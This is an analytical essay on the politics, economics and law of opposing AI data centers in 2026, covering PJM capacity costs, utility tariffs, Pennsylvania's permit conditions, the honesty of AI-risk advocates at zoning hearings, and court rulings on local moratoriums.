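
PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024. It will be $325 for the year beginning in June 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), from the independent firm that oversees PJM's markets, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the charges in the last four auctions to data centers. The firm estimates that this added $10.48 to an average wholesale price of $116.53 per MWh from January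 through July 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount.

The true effect may be larger, because the estimate leaves out any increase data centers caused in the price of energy itself or in transmission costs. But data centers are only one reason bills have gone up. Wholesale power cost $38 more per MWh in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Higher energy prices accounted for $23 of that increase, partly because January was so expensive.

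Much of the capacity cost is for data centers that don't exist yet. They accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. Some of them will never open. Removing the speculative projects from PJM's forecast would save customers money without hurting AI companies.

Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, negotiated a cap on the auction price, which his office says has saved consumers over $30 billion. The cap holds down bills, but it doesn't add supply. In the latest auction, PJM bought less capacity than its reliability standard requires. According to Power Magazine, only about 525 MW of that was new or upgraded, which is barely enough for our campus. PJM's forecast of data center demand had grown by about 4,400 MW since the previous auction.

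Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to move data centers from the main capacity auction to a separate one, where they would compete with each other without raising the price for everyone else. This would answer most of the ratepayers' complaint, but so little new capacity is for sale that some data centers might have to wait.

### A worked bill from Ohio

Ratepayers' objections to paying for local wires are easier to meet. Many utilities now have a large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms for very big customers. These tariffs are usually meant to make a data center pay for the equipment built to serve it, even if it uses less power than promised.

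Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff for data centers served by AEP Ohio in July 2025. It covers new data centers of 25 MW or more, and existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. Under the main terms listed by the law firm Vorys, a data center can take up to four years to reach full power and must then remain a customer for at least eight more. Each month it must pay for a minimum share of the capacity it reserved, up to 85 percent, compared with 65 percent under the old tariff. Companies with weaker credit must also put up more collateral.

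Suppose our campus reserves 500 MW and AEP Ohio charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand. That price is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and it covers only the wires. After the four-year ramp, the monthly bill would be:

| | Campus draws 500 MW | Campus draws 200 MW | Campus never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | $5 million | $2 million | $0 |
| 65% minimum | $5 million | $3.25 million | $3.25 million |
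| 85% minimum | $5 million | $4.25 million | $4.25 million |

If the campus never opened, the developer would owe $408 million over the eight years, and other customers would be much less likely to have to pay for an unused substation. If the campus did open, the tariff would be a minor expense. The full wires bill of $60 million a year is about 1 percent of the $5.8 billion a year that 500 MW of computing would rent for at the price Microsoft is paying Nebius.

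The tariff might even help serious developers. AEP Ohio (2025) told customers in a letter that companies already waiting in central Ohio had 45 days to request a formal study of their connection and pay a fee. This gives speculators without tenants good reason to drop out, which shortens the line for everyone else.

Ohio's official consumer advocate supported the settlement, but the state's manufacturers did not. Their expert testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). This could happen, for example, if guaranteed payments encourage a utility to build more than it needs, since utilities earn a return on what they build. The association wants lower bills for its members, but it is right that the tariff doesn't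 guarantee them. WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the regulator added a minimum monthly charge for new data centers and, in the same decision, let AEP Ohio collect $11 million more from its customers.

AEP Ohio is also in the PJM region, so a data center there can pay for all the wires and transformers it uses and still raise the price of capacity for households in New Jersey.

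### What the companies have promised

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) says they promised to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centers need and to pay for the equipment that delivers it. TechInformed reports that they also agreed to negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the electricity. By July, 23 governors and 187 utilities and developers had signed an expanded version, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center 'ratepayer protection pledge'* (2026).

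Microsoft had already said in January that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. Anthropic wasn't one of the seven signers, but in February it made a promise that goes further in one respect. It said it would pay for grid upgrades and, where new generation wasn't ready, work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand had raised other people's prices, then cover the increase. This at least addresses the problem in PJM, though outsiders would find such an estimate hard to check.

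These promises are all voluntary, and a household whose bill went up would have no obvious way to enforce them. Colman, Miller and Long (2026), in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*, reported that energy market experts didn't expect the federal pledge to protect other customers. Missoula Current noted that the bill a House committee passed that week would only make state regulators consider similar standards. A promise becomes enforceable when a regulator writes it into a tariff or a company signs a contract that includes it, as AEP Ohio's data-center customers have to.

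### Cutting demand for a few hours

Power companies build enough plants and lines to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of that equipment stands idle the rest of the time. A data center that stopped drawing power during those peak hours could use the spare capacity the rest of the year without requiring new plants or lines.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much new load each of 22 regions could add without exceeding the peak it already plans for. Together, the regions serve 95 percent of American demand. If the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum yearly consumption, the grid could take 76 GW, according to Utility Dive, and 126 GW if they gave up 1 percent.

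For our campus, giving up 0.5 percent would equal switching off completely for 44 hours a year. The lost computing would rent for about $29 million, but the developer might avoid years of waiting for a grid connection. The chips might not have to stop, because the campus could run on batteries for a few hours or on diesel generators, though the neighbors would much prefer batteries.

Duke's Nicholas Institute calls the result a "first-order estimate". The estimate compares total supply and demand in each region and doesn't check whether the lines near a particular site could carry the power. The spare capacity also isn't always where developers want to build. At 0.5 percent, the study found room for 18 GW in PJM and 10 GW in Texas, S&P Global reported. PJM's latest auction assumed about 16 GW of data center demand beyond what was already on the system, so flexible use could cover all of it.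 Texas officials thought 65 GW likely by 2032, and flexible use would cover less than a sixth of that.

Flexible use does little for the climate because, when the campus is running, much of its power would come from gas and coal plants that would otherwise be idle. The quickest way to satisfy ratepayers could therefore raise emissions unless someone also adds clean power.

### How fast clean power can arrive

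Data centers use about 4.5 percent of US electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects them to use 9.5 to 15 percent by the end of the decade (Marshall 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). A developer can build a data center in one or two years, but most clean power sources that run day and night take longer to build.

| Source | Typical time to build | Example |
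|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | One to two years, plus any wait for a grid connection | Gemini, Nevada: about two years, finished in 2024 |
| Geothermal | Three to five years | Cape Station, Utah: begun in 2023, 500 MW planned by 2028 |
| Restarting a closed reactor | About four years | Crane, Pennsylvania: Microsoft deal in 2024, restart then planned for 2028 |
| New large reactor | Ten years or more | Vogtle 3, Georgia: 2013 to 2023 |

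Solar is the only one of these that can be built as quickly as the data center, but it needs a lot of land. PJM's solar farms produced about 21 percent of their maximum output in the first half of 2026. At that rate, matching our campus's yearly consumption would take about 2,300 MW of panels, or one-seventh of all the solar now in PJM. At seven acres per megawatt, they would cover roughly 25 square miles. The campus would still need another source of power during a cloudy week in January. Neighbors who opposed the campus because it would replace farmland may also object to the solar farms.

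Water is much easier to deal with. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, or 48 million gallons a day. The power plants that supplied them consumed about twelve times as much. Farms take more than 100 billion gallons a day for irrigation. A single site can still matter locally. Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumes about a billion gallons a year, as much as some 9,000 homes. A developer in a dry county can use sealed cooling loops and fans, which need very little water but somewhat more electricity.

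### Pennsylvania's standards

Pennsylvania has tried to make promises like these binding. Governor Shapiro announced voluntary standards for data centers in February 2026 and published the details in May. On August 18, he ordered the state's environmental regulator to build the standards into its permit process for data centers above 25 MW.

A developer who wants the better of two permit tracks now has to sign a consent order, a contract with the regulator that the state can enforce. Morgan Lewis summarizes the 33-page template. This is what it would require of our campus, assuming it ran at full power all year:

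| Term | For a 500 MW campus |
|---|---|
| New generating capacity | Enough for the full 500 MW, normally in the same part of the PJM grid |
| "Clean firm" energy | An average of 50 MW from 2027, 72.5 MW from 2030 and 160 MW from 2035, or a payment instead |
| Grid costs | Everything the campus causes "in whole or in part" |
| Jobs | 200 in construction, and 50 permanent ones within four years of opening |
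| Penalty for breaking the main energy terms | $12.5 million to $50 million a day, open to negotiation |

Our campus would rent for about $16 million a day, so at the upper end of the penalty, a developer would lose money by breaking the terms and running anyway. By contrast, the maximum fine that the NAACP is seeking from xAI is a fraction of what the power is worth to the company. Pennsylvania's utility commission also has a model tariff for large users, but it is only a set of suggestions to utilities, as the NRDC's *Governor Shapiro Releases Key Details on "GRID" Principles* explains. The consent order requires terms at least as strict as the tariff's.

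The clean energy terms are much weaker. Until 2030, gas could supply 90 percent of the campus's power, and the developer could pay to avoid the clean energy requirement for the other 10 percent. The required clean share rises slowly enough for geothermal plants and restarted reactors to come online, so developers can meet the terms with hardly any delay.

The capacity term could cause much more delay. Our campus would need about as much new capacity as the whole PJM auction attracted. A developer can build a gas plant instead of relying on the auction, but then it faces the turbine shortage and the air permit. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, concluded that obstacles outside the market are keeping new plants from arriving fast enough. A developer can't remove those obstacles by offering more money.

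Developers can also refuse to sign, though *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) puts them on a slower track if they do. The order is less strict than the governor's announcement, which said the regulator would evaluate applications "only if" developers had committed to the standards. Under the order, the regulator won't start on the other developers' applications until they have all their local approvals and water permits, and it won't issue any permit until it has reviewed every application. These developers also lose the state's sales tax exemption on computer equipment. At Pennsylvania's 6 percent rate, the tax on $10 billion of chips would be $600 million, so most developers of large campuses will probably sign.

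Developers may sign agreements that are milder than the template. PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, from a state environmental group, warns that each developer negotiates its own agreement and that nobody knows how closely the regulator will follow the template. Projects that already had a permit application and a binding power contract in August can replace some of the energy terms. In Texas, conditions were weakened before they took effect. In September the state's utility commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to start up, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

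On either track, Pennsylvania won't issue a permit until the local government has approved the project. This part of the order could stop a campus altogether, because a township can still reject a developer who has agreed to everything else.

### Who would settle

The order quickly divided data-center critics. The head of the state's building trades council called it reasonable and measured, and a manager at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, called it "a strong start". Eight days after Shapiro signed it, Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA (2026) sent him a list of questions. The groups complained that the order mentions noise only once and never mentions greenhouse gases, light pollution or electronic waste. They also asked what happens to a neighboring town that wants to contest an approval.

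These groups would be hard to satisfy with better terms. The template requires developers to offer the host community an agreement on noise, lighting and traffic, and a developer can build sound walls or buy the nearest houses. But no payment will satisfy residents who want the farmland left as it is, or opponents who object to the industry itself.

A good settlement of the climate and ratepayer objections would probably satisfy most ratepayer groups, construction unions and some of the larger environmental organizations, leaving AI-risk advocates with data-center neighbors and committed opponents as allies. That coalition can still win a zoning vote, but it would find a statewide pause harder to win without the ratepayers, because governors cite electricity bills when they order one.

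How much a settlement delays AI depends on a few of its terms. If a developer can meet every condition by paying, the delay is minimal, because the payments are trivial next to the value of opening early. If new clean capacity has to be running before the campus can draw power, the campus might open years late. An AI-risk advocate in the negotiations would therefore care most about clauses like Pennsylvania's alternative payment. The advocate's allies might gladly accept such a clause, since ratepayers are just as well off with the payment if it covers their costs.

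A settlement could also speed up AI development. A campus that agrees to switch off for 44 hours a year might get its grid connection much sooner, and ratepayer groups have good reason to support that bargain. If such deals became common, the campaign against data centers would have helped AI companies get around the wait for grid connections, which has probably delayed them more than any moratorium has.

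## Whether it is legitimate to pursue AI-risk aims through zoning and environmental law

Legislators wrote zoning and environmental laws to deal with problems like noise, smoke and traffic, not to decide how fast AI should advance. Critics say that using these laws to slow AI is dishonest, unlawful or undemocratic. These are separate complaints, since an advocate can be honest and still ask a county for something it has no power to grant.

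Suppose the county commission holds a hearing on our 500 MW campus, and an AI-risk advocate signs up to speak. The advocate could do any of these:

- say the campus will drain the neighbors' wells, although the plans show sealed cooling that needs very little water
- say the campus will raise electricity bills, which is true, but not mention that the real worry is AI
- join the neighbors' group, tell its members about the worry, and let everyone argue from their own reasons
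- ask the commission to refuse the campus because advanced AI could kill everyone

### False claims about water or bills

The claim about the wells is a lie if the advocate has read the plans. Many people who repeat wrong figures about data centers believe them and are only being careless, but they have no excuse once someone has shown them the correct ones.

Masley argues at length, mostly on the grounds of trust, against the view that preventing extinction would justify lying about water. People worried about AI are already asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, and listeners know that people with extreme beliefs often use them as an excuse to break ordinary rules. Listeners can check claims about water, and if they catch an advocate lying, they have good reason to dismiss what the same person says about superintelligence, which they have no way to check.

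He compares the situation to the 1930s, when someone could have inferred from the discovery of the neutron that nuclear weapons were possible. If that person had won supporters with rhetorical tricks, people with other theories would have done the same. By the time the weapons arrived, everyone would have been too committed to their own side to adjust.

Masley also thinks that misleading recruits is disrespectful. He wants to treat opponents of data centers as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question, and a false statistic may put them on a side they wouldn't have chosen. A movement that has to make hard judgments with little evidence will also do worse if many of its members joined because of a false statistic and refuse to question it.

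Masley is describing a temptation, since he knows of no AI safety group that uses false environmental claims, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of his readers pointed out that critics say false things about effective altruists however honest they are, so it is hard to show that honesty helps. That is a fair objection to the argument from trust, but lying to recruits would be disrespectful even if it worked.

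### True claims that aren't the real reason

The advocate who talks only about electricity bills is harder to judge. Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in "The Sincerity of Public Reason" (2011) that people who offer a public justification for a law should believe it is sufficient, even if something else motivates them. Public debate improves decisions only if people offer reasons they think are sound, so that others can test them.

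On this view, advocates should ask whether they would still consider the rise in bills reason enough to refuse the campus if they had no fear of AI. If so, it is fine for them to talk about bills. If they would instead think a better contract with the utility would solve the problem, they are offering the commission a justification they don't accept.

Most speakers at zoning hearings leave out some of their reasons. A homeowner worried about property values talks about traffic because the board can consider traffic. So if an advocate who wants to slow AI doesn't mention it in a three-minute speech, that seems a minor fault at worst. The omission is more serious in a negotiation. If the developer agrees to pay for a new substation to satisfy the advocate, and the advocate then finds another objection, the developer gains nothing from the concession and will trust the next group less.

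The philosopher John Rawls described an easy way to avoid the problem. In what he called reasoning from conjecture, a speaker argues from other people's beliefs while making clear that he doesn't share them. The advocate could say, "I'm here because of AI, but you don't have to share that worry to see what this will do to your bills."

### Joining people who have other reasons

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, defends alliances of this kind in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995). People often agree on an outcome without agreeing on why it is right. Some want to protect endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, and others because an obscure plant might turn out to be a medicine. Such agreements let people cooperate without first settling their deepest disagreements or giving up basic beliefs, and Sunstein thinks a diverse society couldn't function without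 them.

This supports an open alliance between AI-risk advocates and, say, farmers much more than a secret one, because farmers can't judge how far to rely on an ally whose aims they don't know. Both groups oppose the campus, but they might disagree about a settlement. An advocate who explains this at the start doesn't mislead anyone by later voting against the settlement.

In a 1983 essay, the economist Bruce Yandle called mixed coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists," because both groups supported laws closing liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists made the moral arguments, while the bootleggers stayed quiet and sold more whiskey. An AI-risk advocate who lets neighbors make the whole public case against a data center stays quiet like the bootleggers but doesn't profit.

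The companies that already own data centers fit the role of Yandle's bootleggers better, since a shortage lets them charge more. His theory is a reason to look closely at the details of the rules. Economists often illustrate it with the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers even if they burned cleaner western coal. Environmentalists backed the law, and producers of dirtier eastern coal kept their customers. A moratorium that exempts existing data centers could similarly help their owners.

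### What a board or agency may consider

Asking for a ban because of AI risk is the most honest of the four approaches, but a zoning board probably can't act on it.

Most state zoning laws descend from a model act of the 1920s, which lets local governments regulate land to promote "the general welfare of the community". Courts read that phrase broadly when they review a council's rezoning decision. Since *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), they have generally upheld zoning laws that are not clearly arbitrary. A council that refused to rezone farmland for a data-center campus would usually win in court if the record contained any sensible concern about noise, water or roads.

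A special use permit is different because the board has to apply listed criteria to evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The Court ruled that the city could not rely on neighbors' fear unless it rested on factors "properly cognizable in a zoning proceeding". A data center company would get less protection than the residents of that home. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote separately, thought the city's rule would have survived the lenient test normally applied to economic regulation. But many state courts reject permit denials that rest only on general community objections.

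State courts also tend to hold that zoning controls how land is used, not who uses it. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Dexter v. Town Board of Gates* (1975), which concerned a rezoning for one supermarket company. A town can limit a data center's noise whoever owns it. But if the town would allow the same building, with the same noise, to store hospital records, it is hard to call rejecting it for AI training a decision about land use.

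Environmental agencies have even less room to consider AI risk. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of living in fear of another accident. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that federal environmental review didn't require this, because the law concerns changes in the physical environment and the risk of an accident isn't such a change. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court said an agency reviewing a railway in Utah didn't have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The harm an AI model might do after training is less directly connected to the data center than the drilling and refining were to the railway.

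State environmental laws can be broader than federal ones. An advocate could argue that human extinction would be a physical effect. But no court seems to have accepted such an argument about AI, and a judge would probably find the chain of causes leading to extinction too long and uncertain.

A landowner can refuse a data center because of AI risk alone, and so can Congress. A state legislature also has much more freedom than a county board, as New York's cryptocurrency-mining law showed. Legislatures are therefore the main place for opponents to ask openly for limits on data centers because of AI risk.

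### How courts treat pretext

The commissioners might privately fear AI but write only about water in their decision. The closest precedent is California's 1976 ban on new nuclear plants, which was to last until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, so the power companies argued that the ban was really a safety rule.

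In *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. The justices said that a ban "grounded in safety concerns" would have been invalid, but they accepted the state's explanation that it was worried about costs. They declined to look for a "true motive" because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and because the state could have blocked each plant on economic grounds anyway.

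Vermont's legislature was less careful when it gave itself the power to close the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant. A federal appeals court struck down the law in *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013). The legislative record was full of remarks about radiation, and lawmakers had talked about finding another word for safety. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and three justices warned against searching for lawmakers' motives in this way. The other justices didn't join that part of the opinion, so officials can't count on courts to ignore what they say in committee.

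No federal law yet reserves AI safety to the federal government. If Congress adopted the White House's framework, which would bar states from regulating AI development but preserve their zoning laws, a data center moratorium that cited AI risk would be much easier to challenge than one that cited water use. States already face some risk. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes a December 2025 executive order that exempts data center laws from its proposal to override state AI laws. The order also directs agencies to find funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", without that exemption.

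If a council cites AI risk, the developer's lawyers could also quote it as evidence that the council considered an improper factor or singled out a company because of what it computes. Developers in several federal lawsuits already allege that moratoriums target them, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. In *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the law firm WilmerHale expects more challenges, including some under the First Amendment. A court might uphold a decision backed by good evidence about noise and water despite a stray remark about AI, but the county would have to pay to defend it.

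Officials who fear AI therefore have a legal incentive not to say so. Schwartzman's test is a reasonable guide for them too. A commissioner can vote no in good conscience if they think the water problem justifies refusal, even if they have other motives, but should vote yes and write to Congress about AI if they think the water problem is trivial.

### The 2026 lawsuits

Courts have been deciding the first challenges to data center moratoriums on ordinary questions of power, evidence and timing.

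Hill County, Texas, adopted a pause in May 2026, although Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The developer sued for $100 million. *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) named the three officials who had voted for the pause and accused them of violating their oaths of office. The commissioners withdrew the pause after two weeks and adopted a checklist for developers, which the county's top official told The Texas Tribune (2026) was on firmer legal ground. The developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the state's attorney for Logan County, Illinois, declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which allowed a $5 billion project to be considered.

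Imperial County, California, had the legal power to impose an emergency moratorium on data centers, but only if it could show a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The developer argued that community opposition couldn't prove such a threat, and in September the court found that the county hadn't shown enough evidence of one (Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). It is hard to see how a county could meet that standard by citing the risks of an AI model that nobody has trained yet. Ordinary environmental law was more effective at delaying the project. Three weeks before the moratorium ruling, a judge had ordered a full environmental review of the whole complex because there was enough evidence of possible environmental effects (Dodd (2026), in *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*), so the project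 still can't go ahead.

Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* page gives careful reasons for the North Carolina county's one-year pause, including water, energy demand and noise. However, the county had already issued a zoning permit confirming that one developer's 750 MW project was allowed, and the developer said it had spent $11 million relying on that. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reports that the developer won an exemption from the pause.

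Local governments have also won in court. Nashville's council paused permits during a dispute over a site next to the zoo, and the company DC BLOX called the moratorium a "targeted attack" (Nashville Scene). A federal court dismissed most of the company's lawsuit in October (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*), but without prejudice, so the company may be able to try again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). In Hood County, Texas, a judge refused to give two proposed data centers automatic approval (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

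These results favor the approach that the AI Now Institute recommends to places that can't ban data centers outright, which is to set goals for water, energy, heat and public health and reject applications that don't meet them. A developer might call this a disguised ban if no data center could comply, but otherwise it is normal regulation, even if the people who wrote the rules dislike AI.

### Who should decide

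Ordinary people have very little say over AI. They can't vote on what OpenAI trains, and Congress has passed no law requiring tests of frontier models. But companies need land for data centers, and residents can sometimes deny it to them. AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* openly argues that rules for data centers should go together with rules for AI, so that new buildings don't serve technology that harms people. It recommends that Congress leave permits under state and local control.

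Local control doesn't always let residents decide. Commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center despite local protests. In Maryland, a judge ruled that Frederick County's voters couldn't hold a referendum on a data center zone (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). Miklian cites research showing that homeowners with time to attend hearings have more influence over land use than other residents. That objection is weaker where there was a town-wide vote, and the November ballot measures passed by large margins.

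The main objection is that a town shouldn't set national technology policy. A few thousand voters might reject a data center whose models people all over the world would have used, and those people had no vote. The town's answer is that it is deciding only about its own land. That is a good answer from residents who don't want the noise, but it is less convincing from national campaigners who hope hundreds of local refusals will add up to a halt that Congress has never approved.

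Congress could stop states and counties from using zoning and environmental law to slow AI development. In the California nuclear case, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether a state had misused its powers, and the same reasoning applies here. As long as Congress leaves land use to states and counties, they don't usurp federal authority by using those powers. Still, advocates who want a national result should also ask for a national law, as Sanders's supporters do.

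Supporters of data centers also use land-use law to make national policy. When West Virginia's legislature barred counties from limiting data centers, it cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks.

More broadly, Masley finds the politics of the backlash "disturbingly illiberal" and agrees with the economist Alex Tabarrok that the backlash is a loss for the "open access order". The economist Douglass North and two colleagues coined the term for societies where anyone can start a business or organization under the same impersonal rules. If every large building needs the approval of its angriest opponents, builders have to win political favor, and the richest companies are best at that. Opponents can use the same vetoes against apartments, wind farms and power lines.

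This argument is strong against deciding each project by popularity, but much weaker against a short pause while a council writes standards for every applicant. Many moratoriums are meant for this purpose. WilmerHale advises developers that the rules adopted during a pause may matter more than the pause itself.

### Places that receive the displaced projects

When a developer gives up on one town, another community has to deal with the proposal, as happened in North Carolina when a developer left Matthews for Stokes County. Miklian cites earlier research on unequal burdens from wind farms and polluting facilities as a reason to find out where refused projects go.

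When one community rejects a data center and the project moves to another, the move can be fair to the second community. Umatilla County in Oregon wants data centers, and a poor county may value the tax revenue more than a rich suburb would. The move is unfair when the second community hears about the project late, can't afford a lawyer, or has no legal power to refuse. A Texas county without zoning power, for example, is in a weak position if a nearby city with zoning has just rejected the project.

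If a blocked campus opens elsewhere a few months later, that should bother AI-risk advocates more than it bothers the first town's residents. The residents at least keep their farmland, but the advocates have gained almost no delay, and other people bear the burden. Advocates therefore have good reason to prefer statewide rules, or to help the next county when the developer arrives. A national ban could cause a similar problem by sending data centers to countries where residents have even less say. Jacobin raises global justice as one of its objections to moratoriums.

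### Threats and property damage

People may campaign, vote, sue and protest against data centers for any of these reasons, but none justifies threats or property damage. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that activists have thrown acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam and vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Such attacks endanger workers, and intimidation also defeats the argument from local consent, because a commissioner who votes out of fear isn't representing the residents.
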